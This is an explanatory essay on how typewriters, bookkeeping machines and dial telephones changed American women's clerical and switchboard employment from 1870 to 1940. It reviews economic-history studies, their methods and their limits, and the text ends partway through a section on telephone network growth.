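# What happened to workers when switchboards and office machines automated women's jobs

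## Women's telephone and office work, and how automation's effects are measured

Clerical work is office work that records, copies, files, computes or passes on information, such as typing, bookkeeping and reception. In 1870, few people in the United States did this work, and nearly all of them were men. By 1930, almost four million did, and more than half were women. Telephone operators, who connected calls by hand at a switchboard, were a smaller group with a similar history. Their occupation began in the late 1870s, and by the 1910s AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, employed more women than any other firm.

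Typewriters came into offices together with the women who operated them. Dial telephones later removed most of the work of connecting local calls, and after the Second World War computers took over much of the record-keeping. These changes happened long enough ago that researchers can see where many of the workers ended up, which nobody can yet do for artificial intelligence. To understand the evidence, readers need to know who the workers were and what economists count when they judge whether a machine put people out of work.

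### Who held the jobs

Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers*, a web history of the office, reproduces the historian Kwolek-Folland's figures for the decades in which women came in:

| Year | Clerical workers | Women among them | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 74,000 | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 1880 | 150,000 | 7,000 | 4.4% |
| 1890 | 381,000 | 73,000 | 19% |
| 1900 | 708,000 | 214,000 | 30% |
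| 1910 | 1,524,000 | 573,000 | 38% |
| 1920 | 2,838,000 | 1,396,000 | 49% |
| 1930 | 3,739,000 | 1,964,000 | 53% |

The count includes bookkeepers, cashiers, accountants, stenographers, typists and all clerks except those in shops. It excludes telephone operators. Hooks (1947), in *Women's Occupations Through Seven Decades*, used a narrower definition for the Women's Bureau, the branch of the US Department of Labor that studied working women. Her definition excludes bookkeepers and cashiers, so her totals do not match the table's, but the growth is just as steep, from 930 women in 1870 to 1.86 million in 1940.

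Hooks argued that these women had not replaced men, since 1.55 million men joined the same occupations over the same seventy years. But that growth doesn't show how many more men offices would have hired if women had not been available at much lower pay. In Philadelphia in 1890, male office workers averaged about $926 a year and female office workers $433, according to figures that Office Museum quotes. The women's pay was still well above the $301 average for all the city's working women, which helps explain why they wanted the jobs.

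Offices needed so many clerks largely because firms had grown. Adshade and Keay (2006), in *Enabling the Visible Hand*, give the example of Ohio's tire makers. In 1914 the average plant had 622 workers, 11% of them clerical (roughly 70 clerks). By 1937 it had 2,380, more than 15% of them clerical (over 350 clerks). A shoemaker can keep his own books, but a firm with thousands of workers, several departments and (from 1909) a corporate income tax to file needs full-time clerks.

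Telephone companies also had a scaling problem, because each new subscriber could be called by all the others. Hooks counted about 15,000 women operators in 1900, 178,000 in 1920, 235,000 in 1930 and 197,000 in 1940. From 1910 on, women made up at least 90% of operators. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, the most detailed study of how dial telephones affected women's employment, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) put operators at about 2% of the female workforce in 1920 and 4% of young, white, American-born working women.

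### Who could get in, and how long they stayed

These percentages cover only women working as operators at a given time, so they understate how many ever held the job. Internal AT&T memos put operator turnover as high as 40% a year. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that at that rate, a company that needs 100 operators must hire 40 new ones every year and may employ 400 different women in a decade. They estimate that 13.7% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point between 1910 and 1940.

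Many women left because they married. The economic historian Goldin (1988) estimates in *Marriage Bars* that more than 80% of young working women in the 1920s quit when they married or soon afterwards. Most did so by custom, but some had no choice. A marriage bar was a rule or practice against hiring married women (Goldin's "hire bar") or against keeping women once they married (her "retain bar"). Goldin used the Women's Bureau's original survey forms for 178 mostly large office employers in 1931. Only 12% of the firms had a formal retain bar, but they were the bigger ones and employed 23% of the women. Including firms that left the decision to managers raises the figure to 35%. Formal hire bars were more common, at 29% of firms.

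During the Depression, many employers turned discretionary limits on employing married women into firm policy. Of 23 Philadelphia firms that the Women's Bureau surveyed in both 1931 and 1940, ten tightened their restrictions and two dropped them. Such restrictions almost disappeared in the 1950s, when employers ran short of young single women.

Goldin explains firms' dismissal of trained women who married partly by their pay scales. Where wages rose with years of service and the work was routine, a long-serving clerk would eventually cost more than she brought in, and firms could avoid this by dismissing women when they married. Goldin doubts that this is the full explanation, because pay for ordinary female clerical workers rose only 1.44% a year with tenure, and about half of the firms with some kind of marriage bar in 1931 refused to hire married women but kept their own employees who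 married. Prejudice about how well wives worked seems to have mattered too. According to historical work cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, AT&T's preference for single women rarely restricted employment in practice. The share of telephone-industry operators who were married rose from 8% in 1910 to 40% in 1940.

Black women faced a much stricter barrier. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. In *The Negro Woman Worker*, another Women's Bureau report, Brown (1938) counted 3,000 Black women in clerical jobs in 1910 and 11,000 in 1930, when close to two million women held such jobs. About 5% of Black working women had white-collar jobs, compared with 56% of white working women born in the United States. The Bureau's agents surveyed offices in Atlanta and Chicago in 1931 and 1932 and found none where the two races worked together. The Black clerks they found worked mostly for Black-owned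 insurance companies. These women had more schooling than the women in the survey as a whole but were paid less. In Atlanta insurance offices, they averaged $55 a month, while white women averaged $94.

Black women faced exclusion from office work even before they applied for jobs. Eastman Business College in Poughkeepsie, New York, announced in its 1898 catalog that it took no Black students, as Office Museum records. Goldin's *Women's Employment and Technological Change* notes that in 1910, 95% of employed Black women worked in agriculture or in domestic and personal service. A Black woman in 1925 was unlikely to have a switchboard job to lose to automation, and she could not count on getting a typing job instead. Nearly all the research on automation and women's office work in this period is therefore about white women.

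Schooling changed faster than any of these rules. The share of 17-year-olds who had graduated from high school rose from 6.3% in 1900 to 24.4% in 1925 and 49% in 1940, according to the national series that Adshade and Keay cite. This gave employers a growing supply of young women who could spell and do sums, but it also took teenagers out of the workforce. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 20 who had jobs fell from 45% in 1920 to 28% in 1940. Any study of whether machines reduced girls' employment in these years must first account for the growth of high school education.

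### How a task can vanish while employment rises

Many economists now treat a job as a bundle of tasks, of which a machine usually takes over only some. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three effects of automation on the demand for labor. Displacement, the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks people did, lowers demand. The productivity effect raises it, because the machine makes the product cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the firm needs more people for the tasks the machine cannot do. Reinstatement, the growth of new tasks or of new uses for old skills, also raises demand. The theory does not determine the net effect of the three.

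A hypothetical insurance office has ten clerks, six who copy letters by hand and four who keep the accounts. The firm buys a machine that does all the copying, which eliminates six jobs' worth of work. Letters now cost less, so the firm cuts its premiums, sells more policies and needs seven clerks on the accounts instead of four. Cheaper letters also let the firm start writing to every customer whose policy is about to lapse, and it assigns five clerks to this new task. The office now employs twelve clerks, a fifth more than before, though none of them copies letters. Without the new task, it would have ended up with seven clerks, three fewer than it began with, even though business had improved.

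Automation also affects workers whose own tasks remain. Displaced copyists look for other work and compete with the people already doing it, which Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, call a ripple effect. They also estimate the effects of automation and new tasks in the United States between 1980 and 2016 by comparing 500 groups of workers defined by education, sex, age, race and birthplace. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When new tasks added 10% to a group's work, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Because these estimates compare groups with one another, they would miss any gain that automation brought to every group.

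### Incumbents and entering cohorts

The insurance office's growth from ten clerks to twelve doesn't show how many of the original ten kept their jobs. Suppose the manager kept the four bookkeepers, found places for two of the six copyists, and hired six girls straight from high school. The payroll would grow by two even though four copyists had lost their jobs.

The question of what happened to the workers therefore has to be answered separately for two groups. Incumbents already held a job when it was automated. Entering cohorts reached working age afterwards and would have taken such a job had it still existed. An incumbent stands to lose her seniority and the value of what she knows about a particular switchboard or filing system. A sixteen-year-old has neither to lose and can train for something else, but the best job open to girls in her town may no longer exist, and counts of layoffs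 don't include her.

High turnover complicates the first question. If four in ten operators leave every year, a company can cut much of its workforce by not replacing them, and many of the women a machine displaces would soon have left anyway. The loss then falls on those who meant to stay. They were a minority, so averages over all operators understate the effect on them.

National totals make the effect of automation on operators even harder to see. Between 1920 and 1930 the number of women in clerical work grew by 568,000, about three times the entire female operator force of 1920. Even if every one of those operators had lost her job for good, women's white-collar employment would still have risen. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore conduct two separate analyses, one that follows individual operators for ten years and one that compares successive generations of young women in the same cities.

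### Comparing places, guessing pay, following names

Both of those studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places a machine reached with the change in places it did not. Telephone exchanges suit this method well because each one switched from operators to dial service at a definite moment, called the cutover. Lawrence, Massachusetts, had its cutover in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Suppose (the percentages are made up) that the share of young women with jobs fell from 50% to 46% in Lawrence between 1920 and 1930, and from 52% to 49% in Lowell. Since Lowell's share fell three points without the dial, perhaps because of the high schools, the estimate of the dial's effect in Lawrence is the remaining one point of its four-point drop.

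This comparison works only if Lawrence would have followed the same path as Lowell without the dial, but telephone companies automated large cities first. Feigenbaum and Gross found that population explained far more of this pattern than any other trait of a city, so they adjusted for it and checked that cities with and without cutovers were on similar trends beforehand. The check is reassuring but fairly coarse, because their census data begin in 1910 and come once a decade. A city that switched to dial in 1924 has only two earlier observations. Like the comparison of groups, a comparison of cities also cannot detect effects that were the same everywhere.

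Pay is harder to observe than employment because the census did not collect income until 1940. Researchers instead use an occupation score, which assigns each woman the typical earnings of everyone in her occupation. The score drops if an operator becomes a waitress, but not if she remains an operator and her employer cuts her wage by a third. In occupations that men and women shared, the score can also be far from what women actually earned, since men could earn twice as much, as in those Philadelphia offices. A woman who has stopped working has no score, so a study of scores has to be read alongside a study of who was still employed.

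For a long time it was nearly impossible to study what happened to the women who already held these jobs, because women changed their names when they married. Researchers follow a person from one census to the next by matching name, birth year and birthplace. The University of Notre Dame's *The Census Tree* describes how the economist Kasey Buckles found her own great-grandmother listed as Mary L. Gaddie in 1910, as Lettie in 1920, and under her married surname by 1940. The standard files in IPUMS's *Linked Representative Samples, 1850-1930*, a widely available set of matched census records, leave out every woman who married between one census and the next.

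That gap is a serious problem for studying operators. Most were single and under 26 in 1920, so the files would lose those who later married. This could also bias the results, since losing a job may itself change when a woman marries. The work of amateur genealogists has helped, because they often know from family papers what became of a great-aunt. Buckles, Haws and colleagues (2023), in *Breakthroughs in Historical Record Linking Using Genealogy Data*, used their family trees to help build a database of more than 700 million links between the censuses of 1850 to 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross also used family trees to trace their operators.

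## How typewriters and bookkeeping machines brought women into offices

While dial telephones took away jobs that women already held, typewriters sped up writing that men had mostly done by hand, and offices hired mostly women to use them. By 1940, about 1.1 million American women were typists, secretaries or stenographers (who took down speech in shorthand), roughly 9% of all women with jobs. Historians and economists disagree about how much of this growth the typewriter caused and whether the work was a step up for women.

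### From literary piano to office equipment

Inventors had made about thirty serious attempts at a writing machine before Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, began work on his in 1867. E. Remington & Sons, a maker of guns and sewing machines, agreed to manufacture it in 1873 and put it on sale on July 1, 1874 (Hoke 1979, *The Woman and the Typewriter*). The first model wrote only capitals, and the typist could not see the line she was typing. It stood on a sewing-machine base with a foot treadle that returned the carriage. A better model in 1878 added lower-case letters.

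The typewriter's promoters called it a "literary piano" and hoped that novelists and poets would compose on it. They did not expect offices to be their main customers. An advertisement of December 1875 also suggested it as a charitable gift to a poor young woman, who could then earn her living as a copyist. Few people bought one. Remington sold 1,200 machines in 1881 and 1,400 in 1882. Then businesses took it up, and sales reached 14,000 in 1887. By 1900 the company had sold more than half a million.

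Offices wanted typewriters because they had much more to write. As firms grew, managers asked for regular reports from subordinates and sent out more letters and invoices. The fastest penmen could write about 65 words a minute, while the fastest typists managed 90 to 100. Carbon paper, which came in at about the same time, let a typist make the file copy as she wrote the original, so nobody had to copy out the letter or check the copy for mistakes.

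A typewriter was useless without someone trained to use it. In 1881 the New York YWCA, a women's charity, bought six Remingtons and taught eight women to type in a six-month course. Employers soon asked it for more typists than it could supply. By 1890, about 1,300 private schools taught shorthand and typing.

Rashid (2025), in *Keys to Upward Mobility*, counts the people in the new occupation from the original census returns:

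| Year | Typists, stenographers and secretaries | Women among them | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 1,866 | 232 | 12% |
| 1900 | 106,857 | 79,791 | 75% |
| 1910 | 340,392 | 265,905 | 78% |
| 1920 | 668,414 | 584,439 | 87% |
| 1930 | 984,493 | 905,247 | 92% |
| 1940 | 1,206,880 | 1,119,598 | 93% |

The sources disagree on the figure for 1880. Hoke and the statistics in Davies (1982), *Woman's Place is at the Typewriter*, a history of office work from 1870 to 1930, both give about 2,000 women out of 5,000, or 40%. All three sources agree on roughly three-quarters for 1900. The disagreement matters because hardly any offices had a typewriter in 1880. If women already held 40% of these jobs, up from 7 of the 154 stenographers in the 1870 census, they had made much of their move into shorthand work before the machine could have helped them.

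### Rashid's estimate of the typewriter's effect

The table cannot show how many of these women would have worked anyway, perhaps as teachers or in shops. Comparing counties that had many typists with counties that had few would not answer this either. The comparison could overstate the typewriter's importance, because people in counties with many typists may have been more accepting of working women in general. It could also understate it, because other local employers may have competed for the same women.

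Rashid gets around this by predicting each county's growth in typists from the industries it had in 1880, before businesses bought the machine in numbers. The calculation starts with the national growth in typists in each industry between 1880 and 1920, divided by the number of people who worked in that industry in 1880. Rashid then weights each industry by its share of the county's 1880 workforce and adds up the results:

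predicted rise in typists = sum over industries of (industry's share of the county's 1880 workers × national growth in typists per 1880 worker in that industry)

Suppose (these numbers are made up) that printing added 20 typists for every 100 workers it had in 1880, construction added 2, and farming added none. A county with 10% of its workers in printing, 5% in construction and the rest on farms has a predicted rise of 2.1 points. A neighboring county with 5% in printing, 10% in construction and the rest on farms has a predicted rise of 1.2 points. Neither prediction depends on what local employers or local women did after 1880. Economists call this kind of variable an instrument, meaning that it shifts the thing they want to study and they assume it has no other connection with the outcome.

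Rashid compares 29 million women aged 16 to 64 in the 1920 census. For each additional point of predicted typists in a county, women there were 1.1 to 2.1 points more likely to be in the labor force. The lower estimate adjusts for the county's makeup in 1880, and the higher one also adjusts for each woman's race, birthplace and year of birth. Each predicted point corresponded to 3.8 points of actual growth in typists, so the effect per actual point is only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

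Using the lower estimate, Rashid calculates that without the typewriter, women's participation in 1920 would have been 5.6 percentage points below its actual level of 26%, a difference of about 1.7 million women. Allowing for statistical error, the range is 4 to 7 points.

Rashid ran two main checks. The first replaced the American figures for growth in typists with figures from Canadian industries between 1891 and 1911, in case something about American women had driven the American growth. The results held. The second compared counties by their supply of typing lessons instead of by their industries. Local branches of the Women's Christian Association, which later merged with the YWCA, were the first to teach women typing, and 49 counties had a branch before 1880. After 1880, the share of women working as typists rose 0.9 percentage points more in those counties than elsewhere, and the share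 in the labor force rose 2.7 points more.

The second check supports the direction of the result better than its size. In the same counties, the share of women who were married fell by 3.1 points relative to other counties. One extra typist per hundred women can hardly explain three fewer married women per hundred, so these counties were probably changing in other ways too. Rashid treats the check only as supporting evidence because it covers 2% of counties and includes a single census from before the typewriter.

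### How well the assumption holds up

The main estimate depends on the assumption that women's employment was not already going to rise in the counties whose industries later needed typists. The timing supports this assumption, because the link between predicted typists and women's participation is negative in 1870 and 1880 and turns positive in 1900, when typewriters would be expected to have an effect.

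But the early figures also show that the counties already differed. In 1870, women's participation was 0.8 points lower for each predicted point (standard error 0.3), too large a gap to attribute to chance. A low start does not by itself inflate the estimate, and Rashid gets much the same answer from the change in participation since 1880 (1.2 points) as from its level in 1920. However, counties where few women worked may have been catching up with the rest anyway.

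During the 1870s, participation grew faster in the more exposed counties, by 0.09 points per predicted point. That difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its margin of error extends to about 0.35. At that rate, four decades of catching up would add 1.4 points, more than the entire effect. Because the test covers only one decade of earlier change, it cannot rule this out.

Industrial growth also affects the scores. The formula divides the number of typists an industry gained by the industry's size in 1880, so an industry can score high by using typists heavily or by becoming many times larger. A county that had a fast-growing industry early on probably grew too, and gained more shops and factories that hired women. The Canadian check does not help much here, since many of the same industries were growing in Canada.

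Men's participation is a rough test because typewriters should have done little to raise it. It rose by 0.33 points per predicted point, about a fifth of the rise for women in the same comparison. Rashid interprets this as a general benefit from the new technology, but it could equally reflect local growth that had little to do with typewriters. Men's participation also had less room to rise because most men already worked.

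The prediction is also fairly weak. Economists measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic and usually want at least 10. Rashid reports 15.5 or 9.8, depending on the adjustments, but the coefficient and standard error for the link (3.8 and 1.3) imply a value near 9 for the instrument alone. This affects the estimates per actual typist more than the main result, which uses the prediction directly.

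The estimated 1.7 million women are almost three times the number who were typists in 1920. Some of the others could be general clerks, whose numbers also rose in exposed counties. Women's participation rose by about 8 points between 1880 and 1920, so the estimated 5.6 points attributed to the typewriter would be about 70% of the increase. But the calculation assumes that without the typewriter none of the 1.7 million would have found other work, and Rashid's own results suggest that some women went into offices instead of teaching. The evidence that demand for typists drew women into work is good, but the 5.6 points are more likely to be too high than too low. *Keys to Upward Mobility* is also still a draft, and Rashid's page lists its status at the *American Economic Review* as "Reject & Resubmit".

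### Marriages, children and servants

The same comparison of counties links the typewriter to changes in marriage and childbearing. For each predicted point, women in 1920 were 0.9 to 1.7 points less likely to be married and 1.0 to 2.2 points less likely to have children. Rashid calculates that without the typewriter, 1.1 million more women would have been married and 1.7 million more would have had children. Some white women in exposed counties married later, and others did not marry at all. All the doubts about the instrument apply to these figures too, since growing cities also tend to have later marriages and smaller families.

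Although offices hardly ever hired Black women, their participation rose almost as much as white women's, by 1.45 points against 1.55. They moved out of farm work and into domestic service. Rashid attributes this to white women taking office jobs and Black women taking over their housework. Domestic service was harder to combine with family life, because a mother could take her children to the fields but not to her employer's kitchen, and many servants lived apart from their husbands. Black women in exposed counties were about as likely to be married as those elsewhere, but less likely to live with their husbands or to have children.

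The shift into domestic service is plausible, but the housework explanation needs more support. Davies notes that in 1900 about 93% of female clerical workers were single, and in the 27 cities the census studied, 82% lived at home. Most were daughters, so the explanation requires that families hired servants to do the housework their daughters had done. County-level census data cannot show whether they did. Prosperous cities also had more households that could afford a servant, whether or not anyone in them worked as a typist. Black migration into these counties could also account for part of the shift. Rashid adjusts for changes in each county's Black population in the estimates for all women together, but not in those for Black women.

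Rashid also used the genealogical census links described in the previous section to follow 903,150 white women who were single and living with their fathers in 1920 and married by 1940. Typists' husbands earned 17% more than the husbands of other women from the same county with similar fathers. The gap was 9% when typists were compared only with women in other white-collar jobs. Between sisters it was 6.6%, which suggests that family background accounts for a good part of the larger figure.

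The gains were greatest for women from poorer homes. Among women whose fathers were at the 25th percentile of income, typists' husbands ranked about 18 percentiles higher than other women's husbands, while teachers' husbands ranked less than 4 percentiles higher. Rashid's fitted lines imply that telephone operators from such homes also married well, though their husbands ranked about 7 percentiles below typists' husbands.

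Rashid calls the typewriter a "meeting technology" because it put women in the same rooms as better-paid men. The census does not record workplaces, so the evidence is indirect. Typists' future husbands were 9 percentage points more likely to have been in white-collar work in the same county in 1920. The sample leaves out typists who never married, and marriage across class lines was becoming more common anyway. Eriksson, Niemesh and colleagues estimate in *Marriage and the Intergenerational Mobility of Women* (2026) that the tendency to marry within one's class in Massachusetts fell by 61% between 1850–1870 and 1900–1920.

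### Whether the machine or the paperwork brought women in

Rashid's method measures where employers hired typists, so it cannot settle the old argument about whether typewriters or paperwork did more to create those jobs. An insurance company hired typists both because it had typewriters and because it had policies to type, and counting the typists doesn't show which reason mattered more.

In *The Transformation of the American Office*, Rotella (1981) finds that the shift toward women office workers between 1870 and 1930 closely matched the timing of offices adopting machines and splitting their work into routine parts. She argues that the new methods brought women in by reducing the need for firm-specific skills, which are useful to only one employer. A clerk in an old merchant house might spend years learning how that house kept its letters and who its customers were. Teaching him was worthwhile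 only if he stayed, and employers expected women to leave when they married. Typing was much the same in every office, so a young woman could learn it at school, at her own expense, and if she left to marry, the firm could replace her with another trained typist. In Marketplace's *How one machine transformed the workforce* (2021), Rotella called the typewriter "certainly crucial", though not the only cause.

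Davies thinks that growing firms and educated women explain most of the change. She points out that women had always been cheaper to hire than men, so low pay cannot explain why employers turned to them when they did. In her view, firms came to need far more literate workers than they could find among men. Men with enough schooling to be clerks could increasingly become managers or professionals. The number of lawyers, for example, nearly tripled between 1870 and 1900. Meanwhile, more girls than boys were finishing high school, and the gap grew from about 2,500 in 1880 to 19,000 in 1900. The typewriter merely made it easier for women to enter office work, because it was too new for anyone to regard it as a man's machine.

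Women had entered some offices before the typewriter. During the Civil War, when men were away in the army, the US Treasury hired women to sort and package currency and bonds. In 1869 the Treasurer, Francis Spinner, said that some of them did more and better work for $900 a year than many men did for twice as much.

Hoke takes a middle position, calling the typewriter the catalyst for changes that other forces had prepared. He thinks women would probably have entered offices eventually without it. He also argues that the machine would have gone largely unnoticed without those other forces.

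Women entered some clerical jobs faster than others, which helps to test these views. They were three-quarters of typists and stenographers by 1900. Among bookkeepers, cashiers and accountants, Davies reports, their share rose from under 6% in 1880 to 29% in 1900 and only slightly more than half in 1930. Among general clerks it was still 35% in 1930. All these jobs required literacy, so if schooling and the growth of firms fully explained the change, women should have entered them at similar speeds. The typewriter evidently made a difference. But the comparison can't show whether it did so by making training portable, as Rotella argues, or by creating a job men had never claimed, as Davies argues.

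There is also evidence that the supply of schooling mattered. Rashid finds that the share of women working as typists later rose 0.45 percentage points more in states that had compulsory schooling laws by 1900 than in other states, a large difference given the average of 0.64%. The laws made no clear difference to the number of male typists. States that adopted the laws early may also have differed from the others in other ways.

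British evidence shows that women's lower wages and the availability of machines were not enough to make employers hire women as clerks. In her foreword to Samuel Cohn's *The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing*, Strom describes his comparison of two large employers of clerks, the General Post Office and the Great Western Railway. The Post Office was labor-intensive, so it had a strong reason to look for cheaper clerks, and it hired women on a large scale. The railway was capital-intensive, so clerks' pay mattered less and its managers could afford to keep preferring men.

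These explanations are more compatible than the debate makes them seem. The growth of paperwork and of girls' schooling best explains why so many women entered offices, while the typewriter best explains why women took over typing so much faster than other clerical jobs.

### How bookkeeping was divided

Bookkeeping is a harder test, because men already did the job. In a small nineteenth-century firm, the bookkeeper wrote each sale and payment in a journal, then copied it into the ledger, which had a page for each account. He added up the columns to check that the two sides of the books agreed, and drew up financial statements for the owner. The statements took judgment, but much of the rest was copying and arithmetic, which machines increasingly took over in the early twentieth century.

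Adding machines totaled the figures that a clerk keyed in. Bookkeeping machines combined a keyboard with an adding mechanism, so an operator could print an entry on a customer's account and get the new balance in one step. For tabulating machines, clerks punched holes in cards to represent numbers, and the machines could then sort and total the cards by customer, product or month. Haigh (2010), in *Masculinity and the Machine Man*, notes that administrative work with punched cards, and later with computers, always included women.

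A firm with thousands of accounts could give each stage of bookkeeping to a different person. One woman might punch cards all day and another post payments, while an accountant interpreted the totals. Sharon Hartman Strom studied this change between 1910 and 1950 in "Machines Instead of Clerks". According to the preface to the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1987), which contains the study, Strom gives the reorganization of the work as much weight as the machines. The number of bookkeepers grew up to 1950, and most of them came to be women. They relied more and more on machines and had fewer chances of advancement.

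So machines that did bookkeepers' arithmetic did not shrink the occupation for at least forty years. This fits the productivity effect from the previous section, in which people buy more of a product when its price falls. If keeping an account costs less, a firm can keep more accounts and analyze them more often. It is hard to say how much of the growth came from cheaper records and how much from larger firms and new taxes, which required records regardless of cost.

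The more analytical work went to accounting, a separate profession. Wootton and Kemmerer (1996), in *The Changing Genderization of Bookkeeping in the United States, 1870–1930*, argue that the shift to women in bookkeeping can be understood only alongside its separation from accounting. Strom found that men in accounting, as in engineering and personnel management, used education and professional rules to keep women out. A woman could therefore work on a firm's accounts for years without being on a path to become its accountant.

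Employers also kept women's pay down by limiting how long they stayed, a practice Cohn called "synthetic turnover". Firms dismissed most women after six to ten years, usually when they married or had children, and replaced them with beginners on the lowest wage. Goldin explains marriage bars in a similar way. Strom cautions that the practice had limits in the United States, where she found significant numbers of older women in offices by the 1920s, some of them managers.

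Women bookkeepers were poorly paid before the machines arrived, though. Davies quotes a newspaper's claim from the 1860s that a New York merchant had replaced a male bookkeeper on $1,800 a year with a woman on $500. In Boston in 1883, women bookkeepers, most of whom would have done their sums by hand, averaged $6.55 a week, or about $340 for a full year.

### Deskilled work, or the best job available

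Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made the most influential case against the new office. He argued that managers break skilled jobs into simple parts to pay less for each part and control how fast people work, and he saw the clerk's decline as a major example. Davies describes women entering offices as clerical jobs were being broken up in this way. As offices expanded, firms divided the general clerk's work among typists, file clerks, billing clerks and others, and women took many of the new positions.

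Some women disliked office work. Maimie Pomerantz Jacobs, who had at times been a prostitute in Philadelphia, wrote in 1911 that her business school was "the beginning of a new era" for her. She became a secretary the next year and quit in 1914, disgusted that her superiors watched her constantly.

The argument that office jobs were good for women depends on comparing them with the other work women could get. Hoke reports that in northeastern cities at the end of the nineteenth century, domestic servants earned $2 to $5 a week, factory hands $1.50 to $8, and typists and stenographers $6 to $15. Office work was also cleaner than factory work, and the hours were shorter. In a 1910 survey of 450 working women in Boston, only professionals had a higher net income than clerical workers.

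These gaps overstate what an individual woman gained by choosing office work, because many factory workers lacked the schooling for it. In 1900, 91% of female clerical workers were white and born in the United States, compared with 59% of all working women. Teaching is a fairer comparison because it drew on the same high school graduates. In 1912 the school superintendent of Council Bluffs, Iowa, calculated that three years after high school a young woman could earn at most $450 a year as a teacher, while the average girl from the business course earned just over $660. He was arguing for the business course, and his figures cover only one town, but they agree with Rashid's finding that women moved from teaching toward offices. Some districts also restricted teachers' private lives, forbidding them to drink or, in some cases, keep company with men.

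Braverman's critics have also questioned how unskilled the new work was. Strom points out that using a typewriter or a comptometer (a fast adding machine with a large keyboard) took training. Mechanization, women's entry into offices and loss of skill did not always go together. Strom cites Cindy Aron's research on the federal civil service, where women hired during the Civil War were not always in unskilled jobs, and Graham Lowe's on Canada, where offices adopted machines and separated men's work from women's very unevenly.

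Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the office job with different alternatives. A typist of 1920 had narrower work and worse prospects than a male clerk of 1870, who might hope to become a manager or partner, but she had better pay and a better chance in life than a woman who worked in a factory. Braverman's argument describes what happened to the clerk's job reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether women gained from taking it. It applies to women most clearly in promotion, since employers who trusted them with the machines still seldom promoted them.

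### The men who had done the work

Hoke, like Hooks, maintains that women were not pushing men out, and the employment totals support them. Subtracting women from Office Museum's counts of clerical workers leaves 72,000 men in 1870 and 1.78 million in 1930, with an increase in every decade. The number of men rose even among typists, stenographers and secretaries, from 1,634 in 1880 to 83,975 in 1920 and 87,282 in 1940, according to Rashid.

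Typewriters put more people's jobs at risk than Rashid suggests. Rashid also argues that they could have displaced very few people because so few worked as secretaries before businesses adopted them. But clerks and copyists also wrote letters by hand before the typewriter, and the census listed many of them under other headings. If the story of the New York bookkeeper is true, a man could also lose his job to a woman who was paid less, without a machine being involved.

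Although the totals rose, individual clerks may have fared very differently. Davies's account suggests that educated men moved up, since firms needed managers as badly as they needed typists. That is likely for a clerk of twenty-five, but less so for a copyist of fifty whose main asset was good handwriting. The men who became lawyers and managers in 1900 were not necessarily the ones who had been copying letters in 1880. Boys who would once have started as junior clerks and worked their way up may also have lost opportunities.

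Davies and Hoke rely on totals and individual stories, while Rashid's linked records follow women. Male clerks should be easier to trace than telephone operators in one respect, because men did not change their names when they married. But almost none of the 1890 census survives, so a researcher would have to match a clerk in the 1880 census directly to the 1900 census, with no census record of him from the years when most offices bought their first typewriters.

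## How dial telephones replaced operators, and why it took so long

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, received a patent for an automatic telephone switch in 1891, but AT&T did not convert its last manual exchange (the local center where operators connected calls) until 1978. Telephone companies had less freedom to change gradually than offices did, because a change in how they connected calls could affect everyone on the network. An office could buy one typewriter and keep writing its other letters by hand.

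### A call through the switchboard

The Bureau of Standards' *Telephone Service* (1921), a federal guide to the technology, describes how operators handled a local call in a large exchange. Each subscriber's line ended at a small lamp and a socket, called a jack, on the upright face of the switchboard. When a caller lifted the receiver, the lamp lit. The operator had several pairs of cords in front of her. She plugged one cord into the caller's jack, flipped a switch to connect her headset, and asked for the number.

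She then checked whether the other line was free. Each line had duplicate jacks along the board so that every operator had one within reach, and a colleague might already have plugged into one of them. She tapped the rim of the nearest jack with the tip of her second plug, and a click in her ear meant the line was busy. If she heard nothing, she pushed the plug in and rang the bell. When the two people hung up, two more lamps lit and she pulled out the plugs.

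A seated operator could reach about 10,500 jacks, which limited how many lines one switchboard could serve. Large cities therefore had several exchanges, and a call between two of them took two operators. The "A" operator answered the caller and gave the number to a "B" operator in the other exchange over a separate wire. The B operator named a free line between the exchanges, the A operator plugged the caller into it, and the B operator tested the called line and completed the connection. Some calls needed a third operator at an exchange in between.

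An A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour at peak times, and a B operator handled 800 to 1,000, or about one every four seconds. These figures come from a Women's Bureau account that Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) cite in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, their study of why AT&T took so long to automate.

### The same call on a dial telephone

According to industry lore, Strowger invented his switch because the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and sent Strowger's customers to him. The Bureau of Standards describes a version of the switch using the example of a caller who wants number 362 in an exchange with 1,000 lines. When the caller lifts the receiver, the line connects to an idle machine called a selector, and the caller hears a dial tone.

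The caller puts a finger in the hole marked 3, turns the dial to the stop, and lets go. As the dial springs back, it interrupts the current on the line three times. Each pulse lifts the selector's metal contacts one level. At the third level, the selector sweeps sideways until it finds an idle wire to a second machine, called a connector, which serves the hundred lines whose numbers begin with 3. The selector finishes before the caller can dial the next digit.

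Dialing 6 raises the connector's contacts six levels, and dialing 2 moves them two steps sideways, to where line 362 ends. If the line is free, the circuit closes and the bell rings; otherwise, the caller hears a busy tone. When the caller hangs up, the contacts drop back to where they started.

An exchange with 10,000 lines needs a fourth digit, which requires a second selector for each call. AT&T adopted a different design for its largest cities, called the panel system, which also let callers dial their own local calls.

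### What growth did to manual switching

A telephone network with N subscribers has N(N−1)/2 possible connections. With ten subscribers there are 45, and an eleventh adds ten more, one to each existing subscriber. With 1,000 subscribers there are 499,500, and the next subscriber adds 1,000. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that a network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion.

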